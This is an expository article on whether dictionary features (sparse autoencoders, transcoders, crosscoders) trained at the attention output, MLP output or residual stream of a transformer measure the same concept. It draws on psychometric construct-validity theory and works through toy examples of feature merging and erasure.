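# Construct validity of dictionary features trained at different sites in a transformer

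## Activation sites and the dictionaries trained on them

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and uses them to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The individual numbers seldom mean anything by themselves, so interpretability researchers train a second network, called a dictionary, to rewrite each vector as the sum of a few features out of many thousands. If a feature is active on statutes and court judgments and on little else, people label it "legal terms" and then tend to treat its activation as a measure of the model's concept of law. Psychologists similarly use questionnaire scores to measure anxiety, which they can't observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which evidence and theory support such an interpretation.

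A dictionary can be trained on activations from several sites in each layer of a transformer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used three sites in every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open model: the output of the attention sublayer, the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream, which is the running vector to which both sublayers add their outputs. Feature 22029 at the attention output of layer 3 is active on female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely to come next, so "female person" would be a fair label.

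Suppose someone looks for the same concept in the layer's other two dictionaries, with the following hypothetical results. The MLP dictionary has a feature that is active on "she" and "her" in any kind of text and raises the probability of feminine first names. The residual-stream dictionary has a feature that stays active for the rest of the biography after the first mention of a woman, but barely changes the next-token prediction. All three features are labeled "female person", yet they activate differently on the same sentence, and removing each one changes the model's output differently. It is unclear which of them, if any, measures the model's concept of a female person.

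Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested dictionaries on words with more than one sense, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. Within a single layer, the two senses activated different features more often in a dictionary trained on the attention output than in dictionaries trained on the MLP output or the residual stream.

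### What sits at each site

Call the vector that enters a layer at some token position h. With normalisation omitted, the layer computes

b = h + Attn(h)

h′ = b + MLP(b)

and hands h′ to the next layer. Attn is the attention sublayer, the only part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which collects a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The MLP then works on each position separately. *MoRFI* (2026) gives the same two equations with the normalisation in place, as a rescaling of h and b just before the sublayers use them. Leaving it out is a convenience that costs something, because normalisation is non-linear and acts on the whole vector. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies it feature by feature and is explicit that this is an approximation.

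Substituting the first equation into the second gives h′ = h + Attn(h) + MLP(b). Expanding h in the same way, back to the first layer, shows that the residual stream is the token's initial vector plus the output of every sublayer so far. A dictionary trained on the residual stream therefore has to account for this whole sum, while one trained on the MLP or attention output has to account only for what that sublayer adds. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) points out that a sublayer's contribution is usually a small part of the stream.

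Some kinds of feature may therefore exist at only one site. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports features for induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and suggests that they are unique to attention. The paper bases this on the lack of any mention of induction features in earlier work on MLP dictionaries, which is weak evidence.

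"Attention output" has two meanings in this literature. Marks and colleagues used the vector that the sublayer adds to the residual stream, after its final linear map, W_O. Lieberum and colleagues used the concatenated outputs of the individual heads, before W_O. In Gemma 2 2B, this concatenated vector has 2,048 dimensions, whereas the MLP output and the residual stream have 2,304. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare directions across sites by the angle between them. This requires the directions to have the same dimension, so they trained their own attention dictionaries.

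Mapping directions through the output matrix W_O partly resolves the mismatch. If z is the joined vector of head outputs, the sublayer outputs W_O z, so a direction d in the head outputs corresponds to W_O d in the stream. However, this map does not preserve angles, and the Gemma 2 models normalise the result again before adding it to the stream.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream could represent only 512 concepts if each needed its own perpendicular direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent many more concepts than that by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, which is tolerable as long as few concepts are present at once.

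Suppose three concepts are represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activation's dot product with the first direction is 1 and with each of the other two is −½. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes those false readings, and the result is exact. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the dot product with each of their directions is 1 − ½ = ½, so both are recovered at half strength. With thousands of dimensions the overlaps can be far smaller than ½, but representing more concepts than dimensions still depends on few of them being present at once. This arrangement also explains why single neurons are hard to interpret, since each coordinate helps represent many concepts.

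A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the overlapping directions from activations alone. For an activation vector x it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + c_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + c_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces one non-negative number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up the decoder directions (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its feature's activation, to give the reconstruction x̂. The letters c stand for learned offsets, and training minimises

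‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

where S is a penalty on activity and λ sets its weight. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a plain rectifier for σ and the sum of the activations for S, known as the L1 penalty. Lieberum and colleagues penalised the number of active features instead, the L0 penalty, and used a function named JumpReLU for σ. It sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Both groups kept the decoder directions at unit length. Without that constraint an L1-trained dictionary could cheat by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

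A feature has two parts: an encoder row, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues forced the two to be the same vector because they expected the direction that detects a feature to agree with the direction that defines it. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the two start out the same but can diverge during training. This matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as a measure, because a label based on when the feature is active describes only the encoder part.

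### Transcoders and crosscoders

Write m for MLP(b), the MLP's output. An SAE at that site and a transcoder for the same MLP have nearly the same loss:

SAE: ‖m − W_dec f(m) − c_dec‖² + λ · S(f(m))

Transcoder: ‖m − W_dec f(b) − c_dec‖² + λ · S(f(b))

The SAE and the transcoder are both trained to output m, the MLP's output. The SAE takes m itself as input and reconstructs it through a sparse bottleneck. The transcoder takes b, the MLP's input (in practice after normalisation), and approximates the MLP's output from it. Transcoder features are therefore candidates for steps in the MLP's computation, while SAE features are candidates for parts of the result. Direct comparisons are needed to determine whether this makes transcoder features better measures.

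Transcoders are attractive mainly for tracing circuits, the chains of features that lead from input to output. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that once the attention patterns are frozen, the direct connection between two transcoder features is linear, so one can calculate how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one. A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip b to the prediction. This term handles the roughly linear part of the MLP, and the sparse features handle the rest.

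A crosscoder reconstructs several sites at once, such as the residual stream at four different layers. Each of its features has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every site it helps reconstruct. Cross-layer transcoders extend the transcoder in a similar way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes them as dictionaries that take MLP inputs and jointly learn to predict contributions to the outputs of all downstream MLPs.

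### Width, sparsity and error

Almost every published dictionary comes with a width, an L0 and a reconstruction error. Width is the total number of features. L0, which is also the name of the penalty, is the average number of features active on a token. Reconstruction error is usually measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖² divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. Another measure, delta loss, is the increase in the model's prediction error when x̂ replaces x while the model runs.

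Allowing more active features lowers the error, and widening the dictionary usually does too. Width also changes the features themselves, because a broad feature in a narrow dictionary often breaks up into several finer ones in a wide dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. There is no agreed standard for choosing the right setting, and McDougall and colleagues say there is no consensus on a reliable metric of quality.

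The three Pythia-70M dictionaries from the opening example show how easily these settings get mixed up with the site. Each has 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, or 32,768, and Marks and colleagues report a single penalty weight, 0.1. For layer 3 they measured:

| Site | L0 | Variance explained | Features active at least once in 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 169 | 89% | 13% |
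| MLP output | 160 | 88% | 25% |
| Residual stream | 68 | 96% | 22% |

The attention dictionary uses about two and a half times as many features per token as the residual-stream dictionary but reconstructs its target less well. If their "female person" features differ, either the site or the difference in sparsity may be the cause. Lieberum and colleagues note that the raw size of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, which changes the effect of a given penalty weight, so they rescale activations before training.

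The unexplained part of the activations also contains more than noise. Marks and colleagues kept it in their analysis as a separate error term alongside the features. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

### Where the labels come from

Dictionaries with 32,768 features, let alone a million, are too large to label by hand, so language models do most of the labelling. Cunningham and colleagues followed a method from OpenAI. They collected text on which a feature was active, asked GPT-4 to describe what the passages had in common, and then had a model use the description to predict the feature's activation on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features of their layer 1 dictionary, "Instances of the letter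 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

McDougall and colleagues used a simpler test. A model writes an explanation of the feature from passages where it is active and passages where it is not. The model then gets a shuffled list of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature.

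Feature labels are imprecise. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature active on apostrophes, whose removal mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". They found two others that also respond to apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and one in words like "don't". A hurried labeller could write "apostrophes" for all three. A single feature can also receive different labels when the labelling set-up changes. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, shows three automatic labels for one residual-stream feature of Gemma 2 2B. One is about individuals or characters in narratives, another is about capitalised letters, and the third reads "names or identifiers". Whether two features share a label is therefore only weak evidence of whether they measure the same concept.

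Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 that averaging scores over a random sample of features overrates some dictionaries. A few features that are active very often but have no clear meaning will hardly show up in the sample, even though they contribute to a large share of reconstructions. The team tried weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

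### Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 is the main open collection for comparing sites. It covers Google's Gemma 3 models in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* page, it was released in December 2025.

| Dictionary | What it reconstructs | Layers | Widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Residual stream, MLP output or joined head outputs, one site per dictionary | Every layer | 16k and 256k |
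| SAEs, wider range | The same sites | Four layers | 16k to 256k; 1 million for the residual stream only |
| Transcoders, with and without skip term | MLP output, from MLP input | Every layer, with more settings at four | 16k to 256k |
| Crosscoders | Residual stream at four layers together | The same four | 64k to 1 million |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All MLP outputs, from all MLP inputs | Every layer, two smallest models only | 256k and 512k |

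The four layers lie about 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent of the way through each model. McDougall and colleagues set target L0 values of 10 and 100 for the all-layer sets, and of 10, 50 and 150 for the single-layer dictionaries at the four layers. A researcher can thus hold width, target L0 and training method constant and vary only the site, which the Pythia dictionaries did not allow. For one combination of width and L0 at the four layers, the release also includes dictionaries trained with different random seeds, which researchers can use to measure how much two features differ when only the seed changes. The attention dictionaries still use the head outputs before W_O, so the mismatch of dimensions remains.

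Other model families are harder to study in this way. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at all three sites of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, taking the attention output after W_O, but they trained no transcoders. They report that *Qwen-Scope* (2026), another large suite for Qwen models, covers only the residual stream. Separate transcoders exist for Qwen3, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used a set of them. Comparing such collections means comparing different training recipes as well as different sites.

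By the time they released Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues wrote that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". A 2025 post by Smith and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Gemma Scope 2, gives the reasons. They had tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by a kind of jailbreak absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did this almost perfectly. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not even fit its training examples, and one that used about twenty features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods without SAEs could match results that had at first looked promising for SAEs. Smith and colleagues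 raised the more basic worry that there is no list of a model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, and that such concepts may not exist.

Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that such probing experiments do not test whether an SAE represents concepts crisply or completely. He argued that even a perfect decomposition might give classifiers that generalise no better than an ordinary probe. This seems right about the classifiers that could use only a few features. The objection is weaker against another result from Smith and colleagues: a linear probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction also did worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. However, both probes concerned the residual stream. Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders and crosscoders, but they based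 this on a general judgement about the field, and their experiment did not compare sites.

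## What a feature is supposed to measure

Interpretability researchers have no list of a model's true concepts to check features against, just as psychologists have never had a list of true traits to check their tests against. A college aptitude test can be checked against students' later grades, but nobody can look up how anxious a person really is. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to test a measure when there is no such record to check it against, and psychologists still argue about its answer.

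### Validity without an answer key

A theory of anxiety predicts what an anxiety score should and should not correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws that connects attributes with one another and with observations a "nomological network". They illustrated it with an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further imaginary findings, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

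Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the instrument. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". For example, a feature could support the inference "this passage is in French" but not "the model is about to write French". Messick also described two ways an interpretation can fail. If a "French" feature is active only on formal prose, it misses part of the concept, a problem he called construct underrepresentation. If it also responds to the accents in Portuguese, its activations contain construct-irrelevant variance. He thought that every assessment has both problems to some degree.

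Michael Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* describes validation as a procedure for evaluating the argument that leads from a score to its interpretation. For the label "French text", the argument would run roughly as follows. The feature is active on some sampled French passages, so it would be active on French in general. Its activity therefore reflects the model's representation of French, which the model uses in making predictions. Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and a list of passages supports only the first.

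*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) holds instead that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A network of correlations guarantees neither. Borsboom's doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), had already set out the argument at length. Psychological networks are so loose that many attributes fit the same place in them. Intelligence, for example, is not the only attribute that goes with more general knowledge and less crime. Even a perfect correlation doesn't amount to measurement. Measuring the loudness of thunder is not measuring the intensity of lightning, though the two may correlate perfectly because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge.

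The same thing can easily happen with features. If all the French in a corpus came from parliamentary debates, and all the debates were in French, a "parliament" feature and a "French" feature would be active on exactly the same passages.

The causal definition requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the score, but it doesn't restrict how they do so. Consider a feature that only tracks accented letters. Whether a passage is in French affects how many accents it contains, and the accents affect the feature, so differences in language cause differences in activation. Read literally, the definition makes this feature a valid measure of whether a text is French. Borsboom and colleagues point towards a remedy, which is to study the process by which the attribute affects the score. In a transformer, researchers can follow this process from layer to layer,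 but they first have to decide which part of it the label describes.

### Four claims behind one label

"The model has a concept of French at layer 10" can mean at least four things.

| Claim | Best-placed instrument |
|---|---|
| (a) The state at layer 10 contains readable information about French | SAE on the residual stream |
| (b) A particular sublayer writes this information | SAE on that sublayer's output |
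| (c) The sublayer computes it from inputs that did not already contain it | Transcoder, if the sublayer is an MLP |
| (d) Later layers use it | Ablation of a residual-stream feature, which means removing its contribution and measuring what changes |

Claim (a) needs some limit on the reader. With unlimited computation, a reader could extract all sorts of facts from the activations that the model itself never works out. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give a precise version. They write an activation vector as Az, where each column of A is the direction of one concept and z lists how strongly each concept is present. Because there are more concepts than dimensions, it is generally impossible to recover z from Az. It becomes possible if z never has more than K nonzero entries and there is a constant γ > 0 such that

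‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries.

Suppose two lists z and z′ produced the same activation vector. Their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries and A maps it to zero, so by the inequality the difference must be zero. Under these conditions, the activation vector therefore determines the list, although an SAE's simple encoder may still fail to recover it.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false, as some invented cases show. Let u be the direction in the residual stream that represents French, and suppose the stream entering layer 10 contains 2u whenever the text is French. If an early layer wrote this component and layer 10 does not change it, (a) is true and (b) is false. The residual-stream dictionary could then have a French feature while the layer's other two dictionaries have none, and all three would be accurate.

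Now suppose the MLP in layer 10 erases the information by writing −2u on French text. An SAE on the MLP output could have a feature that is active on every French passage and nowhere else, so its label would look perfect, even though the stream leaving the layer no longer contains anything about French along u.

A sublayer can also write French without computing it. At the full stop of a French sentence, an attention head might copy u from an earlier word, or an MLP might detect u in its input and add more of it. An SAE on the MLP output cannot distinguish this from real computation, but a transcoder might, because it receives the MLP's input. The encoder row of the relevant transcoder feature should respond to u if the MLP only amplifies it, and to cues such as "dans", "est" and typical verb endings if the MLP computes French. However, a transcoder learns to match the MLP's output and might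 do so by steps that the MLP doesn't take. Gemma Scope 2 also includes no counterpart to the transcoder for attention.

Finally, the stream might carry u to the last layer without any later sublayer using that direction, even though French could be read from it. This cannot be detected from activations alone, however well they match the text, so (d) requires an intervention.

### One concept or several

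Someone who finds a "French" feature at three sites could reply that there is nothing to reconcile, because each site defines its own concept. This is operationalism, which goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman held that measuring length with a ruler and measuring it with light signals involve two different concepts, which strictly speaking should have two names. "French at the MLP output" and "French in the residual stream" would likewise be two concepts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that grades SAE features by the standards of several sciences, concludes that the evidence for a label such as "deception" supports only an operationalist reading, namely that the direction is active on texts that people call deceptive.

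Treating each dictionary as the definition of the concept it measures has the advantage that nobody can carry a finding from one site to another without checking. The main objection is that no observation could then show that a feature was a poor measure. As the philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out, if the dictionary defines the concept, it measures that concept automatically.

The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that if each measurement procedure defined its own concept, concepts would multiply without end. The all-layer SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 alone would allow up to twelve concepts of French in every layer, one for each combination of site, width and target sparsity. It is unclear whether a new training seed would create twelve more. Bridgman was wary of leaving out any detail of a measurement. In discussing how to measure a moving streetcar, he asked whether to jump on from behind with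 the ruler or be picked up in front.

Bridgman allowed two operations to share a name if their results agreed wherever both applied. The commentary *Operationism again* replies that, without an underlying concept, such agreement means no more than someone's temperature and waist measurement both happening to be 37. For the same reason, an operationalist has little basis for predictions about new data. If two French features agreed on every article in an encyclopaedia, the operationalist would still have no particular reason to expect them to agree on text messages.

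On the realist view, the model has one concept of French, and the dictionaries at different sites are imperfect measures of it. French features that agree on encyclopaedia articles should therefore mostly agree on text messages too. When they disagree, the difference between the sites should explain why. For example, an MLP feature might be inactive because an earlier layer had already supplied the information. Changing the model's representation of French early on should also shift the later features that depend on it.

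Borsboom describes another prediction of psychologists' statistical models of hidden traits. If a single attribute explains several scores, those scores should be unrelated among cases with the same level of the attribute. Features from different sites may well fail this test simply because the sites share content. The stream leaving a layer is b + MLP(b), where b is the stream before the MLP, so any oddity in the MLP's output reaches both the dictionary trained on that output and the one trained on the stream. Agreement between these dictionaries is therefore weaker evidence for a shared concept than agreement between two separately written questionnaires.

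The main problem with realism is that it is hard to falsify. A realist can attribute any disagreement to measurement error, and nobody can prove otherwise without independent access to the concept. Peng and colleagues, however, derive testable predictions from a realist assumption. They assume that a fixed set of "atomic" features exists and prove that, if these combine freely enough, any smaller dictionary that described every vector exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also derive that SAEs of increasing width should recover more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Many features of a small SAE should then reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different data should share features.

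One test of whether features recur across sparse autoencoders (SAEs) used two embedding models, which convert whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in each of five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of data shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

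These results are good evidence against the view that features are just artefacts of a dictionary's width or training data. They don't settle the question about sites, because both the theorem and the tests concern one representation at a time. The attention output and the residual stream could each have their own atoms. For now it seems best to follow Bridgman to the extent of keeping separate names for features at different sites until a shared concept has been demonstrated.

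### Why top-activating examples are circular evidence

A feature's label usually summarises the passages on which the feature is most active. The label cannot then be tested on those same passages, because it was derived from them.

Examining only the passages that activate a feature most strongly hides most of its behaviour. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 passages, of which 500 are in French. A feature is strongly active on 60 of the French passages, more weakly active on 140 Italian ones, and inactive on the rest. Only 30% of the passages that activate it are in French, and it is inactive on 88% of the French passages. Yet the top 20 passages are all French, so "French text" would look like a perfect label to someone who read only those.

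Checking whether a "deception" feature is active on deceptive text can test its label if someone else picks the texts without looking at the feature. The feature may well be inactive on them, which would count against the label. Mechanistic Validity therefore overstates the problem when it calls this check circular on the grounds that a feature is defined by its activations. Cronbach and Meehl similarly required psychologists to support any new interpretation of an existing test with a fresh body of data. Automatic scoring on other passages partly meets this requirement.

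Testing on fresh passages can still fail to distinguish between two labels. If most French in the training corpus is parliamentary, most French in a random held-out sample will be too, and the labels "French" and "parliament" will score about equally well. The test has to include texts that only one of the labels fits.

### A network of predictions for "French text"

The following table is a worked example for a feature labelled "French text". Each row gives a prediction, an observation that would count against the label, and the alternative that this observation would favour.

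| Prediction | Would count against the label | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Active on French novels, recipes, text messages and court rulings | Active only on the rulings | "Formal French" |
| Active on French sentences without accents | Inactive on them | "Accented letters" |
| Inactive on Spanish, Italian and Catalan | Active on all three | "Romance languages" |
| Inactive on English articles about France | Active on "Paris" and "baguette" | "France" |
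| Active on "pain" in a French sentence about bread, inactive on "pain" in an English one about injury | Equally active on both | A particular word |
| Active on the French version of a text and inactive on the English version, whatever the topic | Topic matters more than language | A topic common in French sources |
| Inactive at the end of "The French word for bread is" | Active there | "The next word is French" |
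| Adding the decoder direction makes French words more likely | No change in the output | French is readable but unused |
| A dictionary with a different training seed has a matching feature | No match | An accident of one training run |

Some of these predictions depend on which of the four claims the label makes. A feature that fails only the test of adding its decoder direction may still be a good measure of (a). The phrase about bread shows that whether a text is French is different from what the model represents. The text before "pain" is English except for its topic, but a model that predicts the next word well must prepare for "pain". A late-layer feature that is active there has the wrong label, although it may track something the model represents quite accurately.

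Cronbach and Meehl listed three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the attribute, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. Suppose someone strips the accents from French sentences and a French feature's activation falls by half. The feature may respond partly to accents. Or perhaps the model represents unaccented French as less clearly French, in which case the prediction was wrong. Or stripping the accents may have broken familiar words into unusual tokens, so that the experiment changed more than the accents. The last problem is easy to avoid by using sentences that never had accents, such as "Le chat dort sur la table."

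Some results allow a rough numerical estimate of validity. Suppose half the formal passages and half the informal passages in a set are French, so that formality and language are unrelated. If the feature's activation correlates 0.40 with formality and 0.60 with language, then formality accounts for 16% of the variance in activation and language for 36% (the squared correlations). By the reasoning Cronbach and Meehl applied to a test of creativity, at least 16% of the variance is irrelevant to French, so between 36% and 84% reflects French. They called such a lower bound tentative and expected to improve it by accumulating studies.

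According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that people who test language models for "reasoning" or "theory of mind" should build nomological networks before they build benchmarks. He proposes four steps: specify how the capability relates to simpler tasks and to other capabilities, design a benchmark for each task, check whether scores across many models correlate as expected, and resolve any conflicts by revising the benchmarks or the network. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human cognitive abilities. In his example network, reasoning scores rise with working-memory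 scores and vary independently of emotional intelligence. If the results disagree with the network, he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

Freiesleben prefers networks to the causal definition because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. He considers interpretability's successes, such as features for particular places and objects, too narrow to settle this. His objection is fair for reasoning, but "French text" is a narrow concept, and researchers can intervene on the model's internals to look for a cause. For features like this, they can use the network to identify rival causes and interventions to help rule them out.

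He also replies to Borsboom's complaint that too many attributes fit a loose network. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model. Features are even easier to test, since a researcher can record one feature's activation on as many passages as needed. Researchers often lack a theory of which activations to expect, though. Linguistics and translated texts supply one for French. For "deception", researchers would first have to agree on whether a poker bluff or a fictional character's lie should count. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist means only open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

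## Why the training site changes the features

Even if a model has a single concept of French, and two dictionaries both reconstruct their activations perfectly, their "French" features can differ because one dictionary describes an MLP's output and the other describes the residual stream. Part of the reason lies in the layer equations. Write s for the stream just before the MLP (b in the original equations) and m for the MLP's output. The stream that leaves the layer is

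s′ = s + m

Although s′ = s + m, the sparse code of s′ is generally not the sum of the codes of s and m. For example, we can apply a feature with direction d and a JumpReLU threshold of 1 to all three vectors. If s and m each have a component of 0.6 along d, the feature is inactive on both but has an activation of 1.2 on s′. If s has a component of 2 and m has a component of −2, the feature is active on s and inactive on s′.

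The features for s and the features for m together describe s′, but a list built this way would grow with every sublayer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and therefore 52 sublayers. If each sublayer's output took 50 active features to describe, the list at the top of the model would contain 2,600 features, more than the stream's 2,304 dimensions. A residual-stream dictionary with an L0 of 100 uses an average of only 100 active features. It can shorten the description this much by merging directions that tend to occur together.

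### Merged features

Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors, where a represents Paris and b represents France. Whenever a text mentions Paris, the stream entering the MLP contains 3a, and the MLP adds b. A dictionary trained on the MLP's output then has a feature with direction b and activation 1.

The stream leaving the layer holds 3a + b. If the residual-stream dictionary may use only one active feature here, the best direction is that of the vector itself. The squared length of 3a + b is 9 + 1 = 10, so the feature's direction is

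d = (3a + b)/√10

and its activation is √10, or about 3.16. The reconstruction is exact. The cosine between d and the MLP feature's direction b is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Anyone who counted only cosines above 0.7 as matches would report that the MLP feature has no counterpart in the stream, although both features are active on every mention of Paris.

Removing b from the stream lowers the MLP feature's activation from 1 to 0, but it lowers the residual-stream feature's activation by only 10%, to 3a · d = 9/√10, or about 2.85. Removing 3a instead would lower the residual-stream feature's activation to 0.32. The merged feature therefore measures Paris well and France poorly, whatever its label.

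With two active features, the dictionary can represent a and b separately, with activations of 3 and 1. Whether training finds this solution depends on the data. If every mention of Paris produces exactly 3a + b, and b never occurs otherwise, one merged feature can replace the two without loss. An L1 penalty would also be lower, at 3.16 instead of 4. Training favors separate features only if a and b sometimes occur separately, for example because other texts mention France without Paris.

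Experiments with artificial activations show the same merging under less extreme conditions. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained dictionaries with a single feature on data made from two perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the feature matched the more common one. When the second direction occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of cases, the feature included a component of the second about a quarter as large as its component of the first. When the first direction made the second less likely, the feature included a negative component of the second. Dictionaries with two features recovered both directions when the directions were merely correlated.

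That experiment limited the dictionary's width, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, limited the number of active features (L0). Their smallest example had five true directions, with two present on average. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five, but with an L0 of 1.8, training moved the dictionary away from the correct directions even when it started from them. In a larger example, with 50 directions and an average of 11 present, a dictionary trained with an L0 of 5 learned features that mixed the true directions. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. A dictionary that reconstructs better at a given L0 may therefore have worse features.

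This matters for comparisons between sites because the stream presumably carries more concepts at once than any one sublayer adds to it. If so, an L0 of 100 is a tighter limit for the stream than for an MLP output and will cause more merging in the stream. The matched L0 targets in Gemma Scope 2 keep the number of active features constant across sites, but may not keep the amount of merging constant. Merging probably varied more between sites in the Pythia-70M dictionaries, since the one for the layer 3 residual stream used less than half as many features per token as the one for the MLP output. But both toy experiments involved only one site, so nobody has yet shown how much of the difference between real sites comes from merging.

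Dictionary features trained on real models do sometimes represent concepts that lack their own features. Chanin and colleagues took dictionaries trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, added 64 new features to each, and continued training. If an old feature had been representing such concepts, its direction should shift once the new features represent them instead. The old features shifted along the new directions by more than chance at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

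### Features that erase

In a second example, the stream again holds 3a on mentions of Paris, but the MLP erases most of it by writing −2a, so the stream holds a after the layer. Feature activations can't be negative, so the MLP-output dictionary represents −2a with a feature that has direction −a and activation 2.

| | MLP-output feature | Residual-stream feature |
|---|---|---|
| Active on | Mentions of Paris | Mentions of Paris |
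| Activation | 2 | 1 |
| Decoder direction | −a | a |
| What the stream holds if the feature's contribution is removed | 3a | Nothing |

Both features would be labeled "Paris", and their activations would correlate perfectly, but their decoder directions are exactly opposite, and removing them has opposite effects on the residual stream.

Matching features by activation gives a perfect match here, while matching them by decoder direction gives none. Both results are correct because the first method compares when the features are active and the second compares what they write. A dictionary trained on the MLP's output cannot show the erasure, since a feature that detects −a and writes −a looks like any other. In a transcoder, the corresponding feature could have an encoder row along a and a decoder direction along −a, so the erasure would be visible in its weights.

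Real MLPs contain neurons that work like this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the directions that MLP neurons detect with the directions they write. A neuron that detects "review" as a likely next word might strengthen that prediction or weaken it by writing "minus review". They call the second kind depletion neurons. In all 12 models they studied, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the median cosine between a neuron's input and output weights was positive in the early layers and negative in the last layers.

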